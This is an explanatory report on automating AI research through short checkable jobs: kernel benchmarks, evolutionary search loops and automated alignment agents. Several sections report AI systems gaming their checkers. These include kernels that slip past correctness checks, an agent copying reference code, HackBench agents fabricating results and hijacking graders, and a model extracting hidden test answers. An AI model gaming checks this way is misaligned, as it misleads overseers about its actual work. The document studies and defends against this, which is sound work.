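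Jobs 6 and 9 take little compute to check only when the gain is large, because training times vary from run to run. Suppose the times have a standard deviation of σ seconds, and someone runs the old and new versions n times each. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n), so a real saving of d seconds is twice that error when n = 8σ²/d². If σ is 3 seconds, confirming a 3-second saving takes 8 runs of each version. Confirming a 1-second saving takes 72 runs of each, or 12 hours of machine time in total. A programme that depends on many small improvements can therefore use most of its compute on checks.

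Small gains also don't always add up. If one operation takes 40% of the training time, making it twice as fast saves 20% of the total, and further work on it can save at most another 20%. Two changes that each cut the time by 10% save 19% together if they work independently, but less if they both remove the same delay. So job 9 has to test the changes together instead of adding up the results from earlier jobs.

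The three jobs that can't be checked easily affect most of the others. If the timing script from job 1 stops the clock too early, jobs 6 and 9 will both reward the wrong thing. The proposal in job 7 gets a score only after someone has written the code and tuned the settings, so a good idea can fail because of poor work in job 8. If developers use that score to train a model to make proposals, the feedback horizon covers all the work between the proposal and the score. That might be a few hours here, because the model is small. Job 10 would take much longer and cost much more, but its answer is the one that a company building large models cares about most.

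The table may also leave out some of the work. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that a big research project contains a lot of "dark matter" that doesn't fit neatly into any task category. It recommends combining people and AI for now to shorten the researcher's own feedback loops, instead of waiting for AI to take on ever longer projects alone. In this example, someone might notice that all the best settings in job 6 ran on the same machine, and ask whether that machine is simply faster. None of the ten jobs includes noticing this. A designer could add an eleventh job, "look for anything odd", but it would be hard to define success in advance.

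## Checking kernels and training code

Writing kernels is better suited to short, checkable jobs than almost any other part of AI research. A neural network spends most of its running time on a few operations, such as multiplying large tables of numbers. A kernel is a program that controls how a graphics chip (GPU) divides one of these operations among thousands of small processors and when it moves data between slow and fast memory. Two kernels can produce the same numbers at very different speeds, and anyone with the right chip can quickly measure which is faster.

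Faster kernels are also worth having. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) calls kernels a concrete bottleneck in AI development. According to *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), researchers proposed the transformer, the network design behind current language models, in 2017, but an efficient kernel for its central operation took five years to arrive. Adapting that kernel to Nvidia's Hopper chips took until two years after the chips came out.

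### How the checker works

KernelBench is a set of 250 kernel-writing tasks, from single operations to complete networks. Each task supplies a reference program written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model must return a faster program that gives the same output. The checker generates five random inputs, runs both programs on each, compares the outputs and then times the programs over repeated runs.

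"The same output" needs a definition, because computers round numbers as they go. Adding a million numbers in a different order changes the last few digits, and fast kernels change the order all the time. The checker therefore accepts an output y if it is close enough to the reference value r. One common rule is

|y − r| ≤ τ + τ|r|

where τ is the tolerance. With τ = 0.001 and a reference value of 2, any output from 1.997 to 2.003 passes. Every number in the output has to pass.

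The speed-up is the reference program's time divided by the new kernel's time, so a kernel with a 2× speed-up takes half as long as the reference. The first runs after a program starts are often slow, so checkers discard a few warm-up runs before timing the rest. KernelBench then reports the share of tasks on which a model's kernel is both correct and more than p times as fast as the reference. With p = 1, this is the share on which the kernel is correct and faster than PyTorch.

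In early 2025 the best models beat PyTorch on less than 20% of tasks. The checker helped raise that figure as well as measure it. On tasks of middle difficulty, DeepSeek-V3 beat PyTorch 4% of the time with one attempt and 37% of the time with the best of 100. Letting models see error messages and timings before trying again also helped. But even with 100 attempts at each, DeepSeek-V3 never produced a correct kernel for 34 variants of one operation.

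### What the speed-up is compared with

Anthropic uses the same kind of check when it asks each new model to speed up a small training script. Claude Mythos Preview reached a 52× speed-up, but Anthropic warns that such results depend heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and it warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training. Comparing models with each other or with a person is more informative because they all start from the same code.

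An audit of KernelBench shows how much the choice of baseline can affect measured speed-ups. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that were available in May 2026. Under the usual rules, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with an average speed-up of 1.43×. Those rules leave off a one-line PyTorch setting that sends matrix multiplications to much faster circuits on recent Nvidia chips, with a small loss of precision. With that setting on and stricter tests of correctness, GPT-5.5's average fell to 0.88×, so its kernels were typically slower than PyTorch. None of the other models reached 1× either.

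Most of this fall came from the fairer baseline, not from catching cheating. On tasks that chain several operations together, the baseline alone cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the stricter tests only lowered it to 0.85×. A model can write a kernel without cheating and still get credit for an improvement that any engineer could have had without effort.

The audit doesn't show that models are bad at this work. Each model had five attempts per task and couldn't learn from its errors, which is harder than a real programme of short jobs would be. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a 16-bit number format, for which PyTorch uses the fast circuits by default, GPT-5.5 averaged a 1.63× speedup on the chained operations. They also found that 28% of its correct kernels needed more memory than PyTorch's, which the original benchmark couldn't detect because it only measured time.

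### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI, a Japanese startup, provided the best-known example of a kernel checker going wrong. In February 2025 it announced a system that translated PyTorch code into CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming its chips, and then searched for faster versions. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) claimed speed-ups of up to 381× on one operation and 147× on another. The median over all 250 KernelBench tasks was 1.34×. Sakana also released an archive of about 30,000 kernels, which it described as verified, and suggested that others use them to train models.

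The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported on 24 February that a Twitter user had examined some of the kernels and found them bogus. The system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana confirmed this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The company apologised, promised to revise the paper, and said the system had also found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks.

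Its later work gives a better idea of what the method can do. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported an average speed-up of 3.13× for an improved version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average fell to 1.49× without the tasks that had known loopholes. Some kernels that had passed showed false speed-ups of 50× to 120×.

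They then built a new benchmark, robust-kbench, with more varied inputs and several ways of measuring time. The system still found real speedups, up to 2.5× for the calculations a network does to produce an answer. Gains were smaller for the backward calculations that training also needs. Each kernel cost about $5 in model fees and took less than two hours on four GPUs. The system was fairly good at this short, cheap job, but the first checker had made it look far better than it was.

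### Common faults and their repairs

With a loose tolerance, a kernel that returns only zeros can pass if the correct outputs are all close to zero. *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to the benchmark, reports that METR filtered out 43 tasks for this and similar reasons. Some had outputs that hardly changed with the input, so a kernel could return a constant and pass. One fix is to change the task so that its outputs vary and are much larger than the tolerance. Another is to tighten the tolerance, as *The FM Agent* (2025) did on KernelBench's hardest tasks, from 0.01 to 0.0001. But a very tight tolerance will reject correct kernels that only round differently.

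Predictable test inputs can let a kernel pass without doing the computation. One KernelBench task is ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The standard test inputs in the audit by Zhang and colleagues had no negative numbers, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged. It passed, with a reported speed-up of 374×. The fix was to retest every kernel on hidden inputs, made by tripling the original numbers, dividing them by 100, or reversing their signs. Reversing the signs caught most of the shortcuts.

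Zhang and colleagues point out that if a model learns which hidden test it failed and gets another attempt, it can fit its kernel to that test without fixing the underlying mistake. A safer checker would generate new inputs for each attempt and give only limited feedback on the final test.

Researchers differ on whether input sizes should vary as well. Lange and colleagues found that some of their kernels for simple operations lost speed on sizes they hadn't been tuned for, and counted this as a weakness. Zhang and colleagues kept the sizes fixed because tuning a kernel for one size is normal engineering. Both positions are reasonable, depending on the use. A company that always runs the same network needs only one size, but a public library needs many, so whoever writes the job description has to specify which is wanted.

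**Flawed timing.** A program can carry on before the GPU finishes the job it was given, so if the timer stops too early, the kernel looks faster than it is. Very small tasks are also hard to time. The original ReLU test took 0.013 milliseconds, so the fixed time needed to start a kernel could hide any difference between a good kernel and a bad one. The Stanford lab enlarged the test to take about 7 milliseconds. *The FM Agent* raised the number of warm-up runs from 1 to 32 and the number of timed runs from 10 to 128.

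Another check is to compare a kernel's measured time with the shortest time the hardware allows. To multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, a GPU has to do about 137 billion operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second in the 16-bit format, so the job must take at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.03 milliseconds, but this can happen at the same time. If a kernel appears to finish the full multiplication in 0.05 milliseconds, something is wrong. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends this calculation, which works even when nobody knows how the kernel got the false time.

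**Access to the grader.** Sakana's system ran its kernels where they could affect the evaluation. The Stanford lab describes a related failure in which a kernel does no work but passes because the checker reads memory that still holds the reference program's output. The fix is to run each kernel in isolation, without access to the reference output or the scoring code, and to compute the score elsewhere. Someone should then rerun the best kernels on a clean machine, preferably with a checker that another person wrote.

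Reading the code also helps. Zhang and colleagues had two models inspect the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after all the other corrections. Both models flagged the same six, and a manual review found that four were hacks. The hacks disappeared when the researchers had models write the kernels again without seeing the test inputs.

None of this makes a checker permanently safe. The Stanford lab says that new exploits appear after it patches the known ones, and advises people to inspect anything with a high score. Similar faults are common outside kernel work. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), Zhong, Segal and colleagues audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which AI agents work through a computer terminal. Given only the task description, frontier models could cheat the checker on 323 of them (16%). They propose automating the repairs instead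 of patching each task by hand.

### Keeping the best of thousands

A checker that is wrong once in a thousand times is very good for a single kernel, but less so for a search program, which may produce thousands of candidates and keep the one with the best score.

Suppose each candidate has a probability q of being a false pass, meaning a kernel that cheats or is wrong but gets through anyway. If the candidates are independent, the chance of at least one false pass among N candidates is

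1 − (1 − q)^N

With q = 0.001, the chance is about 10% for 100 candidates, 63% for 1,000 and 99.3% for 5,000.

Suppose kernels that pass legitimately reach at most a 2× speedup, while a false pass typically shows 50×. With 5,000 candidates, there will be about five false passes. If half of the candidates pass legitimately, false passes make up only 0.2% of accepted kernels. Yet the top-ranked kernel is almost certainly a false pass, because the search ranks kernels by reported speedup, which the fault inflates.

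A second check reduces the problem, but it has to catch nearly all the false passes. If it catches 90% of them, q falls to 0.0001 and the chance that one survives among 5,000 candidates is still 39%. Getting that chance below 1% requires a combined false-pass rate of about two in a million. The second check can be slow and compute-heavy, since it only has to go down the list from the top until a kernel passes. It also has to look for different faults from the first, because repeating a flawed test would pass the same bad kernels again.

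Even after the stricter tests, Zhang and colleagues found four hacks among the 453 fast kernels in their audit, a rate of about 0.9%. At that rate, a batch of 100 such kernels has a 59% chance of including at least one hack. The true rate may be higher, because the manual review covered only kernels that both models had flagged.

When scores are noisy, choosing the best one overstates the improvement, even without cheating. For example, the time of a five-minute training run might vary randomly with a standard deviation of 3 seconds. If a search tries 1,000 changes that have no effect, the fastest run will on average look almost 10 seconds faster than normal. Timing the winner again several times corrects this.

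### Cheating in longer research jobs

Training code gives a model more ways to cheat than a kernel does, because the output is a trained network and the checker usually measures only its final score. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR gave agents a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Some agents froze parts of the network or stopped training as soon as the network reached the target. METR needed the contest's maintainer to separate these brittle gains from real improvements.

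*Aligning Autoresearch* also introduces HackBench, a collection of 169 records of agents working on 13 machine-learning research tasks. Every record contains reward hacking. The agents cheated of their own accord in 41 of them, and the researchers had a model insert hacks into the other 128. They sorted the hacks into eight categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | Writing a false results file |
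| Grader hijack | Changing the scoring code to keep the best run instead of the average |
| Label leakage | Training on the held-out test data |
| Omission | Reporting the best version of a model when the rules ask for the last |
| Synthetic substitution | Using a smaller model than the one the task requires |
| Skipping the work | Presenting saved predictions from older methods as a new method |
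| Overfitting | Adjusting predictions to match known proportions in the test set |
| Measurement exploit | Returning meaningless text quickly in a test of speed |

HackBench includes only records with a hack, so it can't be used to measure how often agents cheat. It reports that in early trials agents rarely cheated when the instructions explicitly prohibited it, so a clear prohibition is a sensible and easy first step.

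The benchmark measures whether another model can find the cheating. This is difficult because the median record has 264 commands and more than a million characters, and only one of the commands is part of a hack. Claude Opus 5 did best. On average, 70% of the commands it flagged were part of a hack, and it found 73% of all the commands that were part of one. Its combined F1 score was 65 out of 100, and the weakest of the eight models scored 32. These figures don't include false alarms on honest work, which would matter a lot in a company where most work is honest.

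Short jobs may make hacks easier to find, because a reviewer can read 20 commands more carefully than 264 and can see exactly which inputs the job received. Li and colleagues didn't test this, and a hack spread over several jobs could be harder to recognise.

Cheating can also make it impossible to measure how capable a model is. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests in one task and extracted source code containing the expected answer in another. The estimate of its 50% time horizon varied with how such attempts were scored, even though the model's behaviour was the same. Counting them as failures, METR's normal rule, gave 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. According to R&D World, leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of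 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

### A wrong reward in a short job

When developers train a model on a checker's score, the model can learn to exploit the checker's faults. Suppose the reward is the speed-up, legitimate kernels average 1.2×, and one attempt in a thousand is a false pass that scores 374×, like the ReLU kernel. Those false passes account for about a quarter of all the reward. If training makes them ten times as common, they account for about three quarters. Developers can weaken this effect by capping or rescaling the reward, but false passes will still become more common if they score higher than legitimate kernels.

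*Kevin* (2025) describes a model that its developers trained on 180 KernelBench tasks, each small and quick to score. The model sometimes copied the reference program instead of writing a kernel, and the developers had to add strict rules to stop it from getting a reward for this.

The short feedback horizon didn't prevent this, because the trick was rewarded within the job, and running a quick check thousands of times gives training many chances to find such a trick. But short jobs do let people find and fix the fault sooner, ideally before the kernel goes into a company's training code, whereas a six-month project might give them only one chance to notice it. They can rerun a suspicious kernel on new inputs the same afternoon, correct the checker and retest every earlier winner.

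## Running a search loop around a fixed model

Someone with a good checker can ask a large language model (LLM) for thousands of versions of a program and build on the best ones. Researchers call this LLM-guided evolutionary search. It adapts older methods that imitate natural selection by altering candidates, scoring them and discarding the weak ones. Those methods mostly made random changes, whereas an LLM can read the code and suggest a change that has some chance of helping.

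### How the loop works

The user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and a checker that returns a score. The starting program can be quite naive. The rest is a short loop:

```
population = [(starting program, its score)]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent   = pick a program, favouring high scores
    examples = pick a few other programs
    child    = model(problem, parent, examples, scores)
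    score    = checker(child)
    if child runs and passes the checks:
        add (child, score) to population
    if population is full:
        remove the weakest programs
return the best program
```

Many systems divide the population into islands, groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs, so that one early success doesn't take over the whole population. Some also keep a diversity archive, a grid that sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best program in each cell.

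Keeping a population of programs can help because the loop can build on earlier improvements. Suppose a good program needs five separate improvements, and each call to the model has a 1 in 20 chance of finding any particular one. If the chances are independent, about one call in 3.2 million finds all five. A loop that keeps each improvement and then looks for the next needs about 20 calls for each, or 100 in total. This works only if each improvement raises the score by itself. The loop will probably discard a change that helps only after a later one has been made.

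A search loop can make progress over a long period without long-horizon training because the model doesn't have to change. A search can run for weeks and make 10,000 calls to the model, but each call is a short job, and nobody adjusts the model based on how the search turned out. The progress is stored in the population of programs, where people can read it. The search selects programs by their results, so it can still favour one that exploits the checker, but the model doesn't learn to exploit the checker more often. The model still keeps whatever it learned in earlier training.

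### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

The method began with FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2024. FunSearch evolved short functions that construct mathematical objects or make simple decisions, such as which bin to put an item in. According to Smith (2026) in *The Little Scientist*, the search for one mathematical construction took 2 million programs and cost $800 to $1,400 in cloud computing.

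Its successor, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), can evolve entire codebases. It uses a fast model, Gemini Flash, to try many ideas and a stronger one, Gemini Pro, for better suggestions. In one search, it found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, after 15 successive changes. The previous best method for this case, from 1969, takes 49. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

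AlphaEvolve also made an important kernel in Gemini 23% faster, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. If 23% faster means that the same work takes 1/1.23 of the time, the change cut the kernel's running time by about 19%, so the kernel must have accounted for about 5% of the total training time. Even a kernel that took no time at all would therefore have saved only about 5%. A 1% saving is worth a lot of money on a run of that size, but it is a small step towards automating AI research.

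Google DeepMind reports that the search replaced weeks of expert work on kernels with days of automated experiments. It also sped up FlashAttention, an already heavily optimised kernel, by up to 32.5%, and found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) called the system a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. The payments company Klarna reportedly used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These are the developer's own claims, and Klarna's gain may be due as much to inefficiencies in its original code as to the search.

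Setting up the checker may take longer than running the search. Google DeepMind said it could set up most of its mathematical experiments in hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months working out the constraints and scores that would guide it to valid solutions. This is probably because many open problems in mathematics already have an exact quantity to maximise, while a scientist may learn what the score left out only after a useless program gets the top score.

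Other groups have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. According to Smith, ShinkaEvolve set records on several tasks with as few as 150 attempts.

### Ten records for $27.72

The loop has also become affordable for individuals. Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, ran a version of about 400 lines overnight on a home PC. The task was to fit a given number of circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a complete new solver in each round, and a separate checker verified that no circles overlapped. The loop kept only the best solver and a list of recent ideas, rather than a population of solvers. It beat ten records on Packomania, a public database of packings, by 2.4% to 5.4%. Using the model cost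 $27.72.

But the starting solver beat all ten records before the model had suggested anything. The 14 rounds of search then added about 1% to the total score.

The old records also seem to have been weak. The records for 102, 103, 105 and 106 circles were all lower than the record for 101. Anyone could have beaten the record for 102 by taking the record packing of 101 circles and adding a tiny circle in a gap. So the result is good evidence that the loop is cheap and easy to build, but it does little to show that the search finds things people can't.

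Sander's log shows how quickly a search can run out of improvements. The first five rounds cost $4.96 and added 0.57 to the starting total score of 59.39, while the last nine cost $22.76 and added 0.02. Stopping the search after four rounds with almost no improvement would have saved half the money.

### Whether the loop beats repeated attempts

Sander didn't test whether the model could have done as well by starting afresh each time and keeping its best attempt. Smith, an independent researcher, ran a comparison of this kind on the genetics problem of writing a program that finds the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to.

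Smith originally wanted to show that a model does better if it follows the scientific method. In each round, the model had to write down a hypothesis, predict the score, change the code, run the test and explain any difference from the prediction. If progress stopped, a second agent suggested a new way to think about the problem. The system produced a program that was more accurate than STREME, a standard tool for this work, and ran 11 times as fast.

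Smith then tested ten versions of the loop, most of them with some part of the procedure removed. Each version had ten runs of at least 15 rounds. For comparison, Smith had the same model (GLM-4.7) make about 200 independent attempts with two prompts, and calculated how good the best of 15 attempts would be on average. Seven of the ten loops failed to beat this average for one of the prompts. The full scientific procedure did clearly worse than independent attempts for both prompts, and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The model's predictions weren't much use either, since the actual score fell within the predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the version.

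The simplest loop did best. Its prompt contained only the problem, the testing instructions, the starting program and the last attempt. It scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 for the best of 15 independent attempts and 0.79 for the full procedure.

This advantage disappeared on new data. The loops had been improving their scores on only 15 proteins. When Smith tested the programs on 53 others, the best from the simplest loop scored 0.874 and the best independent attempt scored 0.876. Three open-source evolutionary systems reached 0.85 to 0.86, and a modified version of one of them produced the best program, at 0.882. Searching further could also lower scores on new data. In one run, the score on the new data rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699, while the score the loop was optimizing kept rising.

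Smith concludes that these systems mostly sample and recombine what the model learned in training. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one researcher's test of one model on one task. The model could nearly match the loops in a single attempt, which left little room for a population to accumulate improvements. AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication method took 15 successive changes and looks like a different case, although Google DeepMind's announcement includes no comparison with independent attempts. It is worth comparing the loop with independent attempts before running a long search, because independent attempts are simpler and can all run at the same time.

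### Why a search gets stuck

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case of a stalled search in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research*. They used an open-source copy of AlphaEvolve to improve a program that predicts the properties of molecules. After 100 rounds, the score had risen only from 0.791 to 0.797. The best program came from a single revision of the starting one, and further refinements did not improve on it. When they added a step in which the model searched the scientific literature and wrote a proposal before changing any code, the score reached 0.815.

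A search can also get stuck retrying the same strategy, because two programs may look very different but use the same one, and their scores don't show this. *SEAEVO* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) stores a short description of the strategy with each program and groups the programs by these descriptions. When the model is about to change a program, the system also shows it two other strategies, preferably ones that solved test cases the program failed. Every ten rounds, a model reads the stored descriptions and scores and lists which strategies are still improving, which have stalled and which have hardly been tried. One round in five uses none of this guidance, in case it is wrong.

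Adding this layer to existing systems raised scores on four computer-systems tasks by an average of 20.6%. Luo and colleagues repeated each experiment only three times, so the exact figure may not hold up. The result is still encouraging for the use of short jobs, because written descriptions helped without any change to the model.

Asking for more unusual ideas doesn't seem to work. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, 2026) ran the same loop with 15 models on eight tasks, from planning routes to improving prompts, and collected about 72,000 candidates. Models that produced more novel candidates didn't get better final results. The best predictor of a model's final result was how often it improved on the best score so far, even by a little. This explained about twice as much of the difference between models as their performance without search did.

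A run that keeps improving its best score will tend to finish with a high one, so part of this result is almost true by definition. But a few large jumps didn't matter more than many small steps, though they could have. Novelty helped when the search stayed close to solutions that already worked. This fits SeaEvo's approach of refining a strategy while it still improves and moving on when it stops. The models were mostly old ones, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and newer models may behave differently.

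### Five-minute training runs

AI researchers can use the same loop on the code that trains a model. The best-known example is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released in March 2026. An AI agent edits a single file that contains a small language model and its training code. It can change the network's design, the training algorithm or any settings. It must not change a second file, which prepares the data and measures the result. A person writes the agent's instructions in a third file.

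Garry's List, a commentary site, quotes Karpathy's announcement that every training run lasts exactly five minutes. The score is the average number of bits the trained model uses per byte to encode text it hasn't seen. Scores stay comparable even if the agent changes how the model splits text. The agent keeps a change if it lowers the score, then tries another.

Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy let an agent run for two days, during which it did 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training. About 97% of the experiments therefore led to nothing he kept. At five minutes each, 700 consecutive experiments would take about 58 hours, which is longer than two days, so some may have overlapped or stopped early, or the settings may have differed from the published ones.

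Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger model, and it trained 11% faster. This is better evidence than the scores from the search, because the agent hadn't tuned the changes for the larger model. But that model was still fairly small. A five-minute limit favours changes that help early in training, and some of those may do nothing, or do harm, in a run that lasts months.

Searching at full size to avoid this problem isn't practical. Running 700 one-day experiments on one machine would take almost two years. Even for small models, training takes up most of the search time. *CliffSearch* (Mroueh, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) evolved training algorithms and network designs with a population of eight over only three generations. The model calls for such a search cost less than about $10, while most of the running time went on training and testing the candidates.

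*CliffSearch* also has a model review every candidate. Only candidates that score above the median and that the reviewer considers correct and original can become parents. This might stop a bad program with a good score from spreading, but the reviewer can miss mistakes. One approved design had an average loss of 0.00733 when predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays. On the usual scale, that means giving the right character a probability of about 99% in text the network hasn't seen, which is better than anyone could do. Unless the loss was scaled unusually, the design probably let the network see the character it was supposed to predict.

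People can also help a search by telling it where to look. In a Hacker News discussion, Karpathy said he had told the agent to take ideas from another project that speeds up training small models. After the loop tested these ideas, the time needed to match GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, fell from 1.8 to 1.65 hours. Some of the gain came from changes to the network's design.

In all of these examples, a computer can calculate the score in minutes. The loop needs that score to select which programs to keep, so it is little help with research jobs that are hard to check.

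### Training the model inside the loop

Some recent systems train the model during the search instead of leaving it fixed. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) combines evolutionary search with reinforcement learning, so the model learns from its attempts as the search runs. Using a small open model with 8 billion parameters, it found new best results on two problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, including circle packing. Across two models and four tasks, searches with training consistently beat searches without it. The trained models also improved programs faster on tasks they hadn't trained on.

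*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) reports significantly better results than ThetaEvolve with the same model and amount of computing. It attributes this partly to a training objective designed for discovery. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes the average score, but setting a new record takes only one excellent program, even if the others are bad.

Developers who want the best results therefore have a reason to train the model during the search. Doing so removes the simplest safety argument for the loop, that nobody trains the model. But the training doesn't have to be long-horizon. If each program gets its reward as soon as the checker scores it, the feedback horizon is a few minutes, even if the search goes on for a month.

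The feedback horizon would become much longer if developers also rewarded a program for what its descendants achieved. They might do this because a program with a mediocre score can be a useful step towards a very good one. But then a suggestion in round 10 could earn a reward for a record in round 500, which would encourage the model to prepare for later rounds. To determine the feedback horizon, an auditor would therefore need to know which scores count towards each reward, not just how long the search runs.

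Even with immediate rewards, training the model during the search makes the checker's mistakes harder to undo. With a fixed model, someone can delete a program that cheated, along with its descendants, but if the model has learned from that program's score, deleting the program doesn't remove what the model learned. An objective that gives extra weight to the highest scores could make this worse, because false scores are often the highest. And if useful skills carry over to new tasks, as they did in ThetaEvolve, a habit of exploiting checkers might too.

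As a precaution, developers could train a temporary copy of the model for each search, then delete the copy and keep only the program it found. The next search would start from the original model. Developers may be reluctant to do this because they would lose the copy's improvement on other tasks.

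## Handing over a research question that has a score

In a search loop, people design the procedure and a model suggests the next program. Anthropic has tested a looser arrangement, in which people supply an entire research question and a way to score the answers, and AI agents decide which experiments to run. This falls between single jobs and open-ended research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found in two case studies that agents can already do all the engineering for open-ended research. But in that kind of research, agents have no score they can use to judge whether a finding is any good.

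### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers can study a small version of this problem by having a weak model label the training examples for a stronger one. The weak model makes mistakes, and the strong model may learn to copy them. Ideally, the strong model would use what it already knows to do better than the weak one.

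In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had about half a billion parameters and the student about 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The measure was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's test score (the floor), c is the strong model's score after training on correct labels (the ceiling), and s is the strong model's score after training with only the weak teacher's help. If the floor is 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the new method scores 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

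The researchers gave each agent its own isolated computing environment with the correct labels removed. The agents could train models, share findings and code with each other, and send predictions to a remote server that returned a PGR. A training run took less than two hours, so the agents could test many ideas.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing and model use. At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have worked 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about who is the better researcher. But the agents cost only $22 an hour, so they can be worth using even if they are no better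 per hour than people.

One method that reached 0.93 searched without labels for a pattern inside the strong model that separated right answers from wrong ones. It gave more weight to training examples where this pattern agreed with the teacher. It then made small changes to the model, favouring those that kept its answers confident and consistent when the two replies swapped places.

### How far the method transferred

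The agents could submit predictions to the same test as often as they liked, so some of the 97% may come from fitting that test. Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the agents' methods on maths and programming tasks. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code.

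Anthropic also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues say it had scored 0.78 on the original task. If they are right, the trial does not show whether the 0.97 method would work at that scale.

The method that failed needed the untrained model to have clear preferences between replies, but on production data those preferences were too weak. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured the preferences badly, since they asked the model only for a one-letter answer. A single failed attempt isn't strong evidence that such methods can't scale, but it fits the results on code, where the agents' ideas also depended on features of the models and data they had worked with.

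### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gave agents a broader set of questions. These covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals). For each failure, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had to find a training method that made it less frequent in a small open model.

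The agents worked on three to five public benchmarks per failure. On each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score. The overall score is the geometric mean of the fractions of each gap that a method closes, which is the nth root of the product of n fractions. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of three gaps gets 43%. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 0% gets zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving only the easy benchmarks.

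Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Before each attempt, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method, so it couldn't change the explanation after seeing the result. Another copy of Claude read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Each approved program trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate evaluator scored the trained model.

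The best method for each of the ten failures closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. Each also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen.

The evaluator disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions. This check was fairly loose because, with the number of test questions used, a score had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points before a method failed. All ten winning methods lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

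### Larger models and a separate audit

A fix isn't much use if it works only on the model it was developed for, so Chen and colleagues moved the deception method from a 2-billion-parameter model to a 9-billion-parameter one, 4.5 times larger. It still reduced deception on the unseen benchmark. The methods for the other failures also kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, though the largest of these had only about 14 billion parameters.

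They also used Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which an auditor model invents a situation and talks to the model under test, and a judge model rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The agents had not optimised their methods for this audit. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so the audit could share blind spots with the Claude agents that designed the methods.

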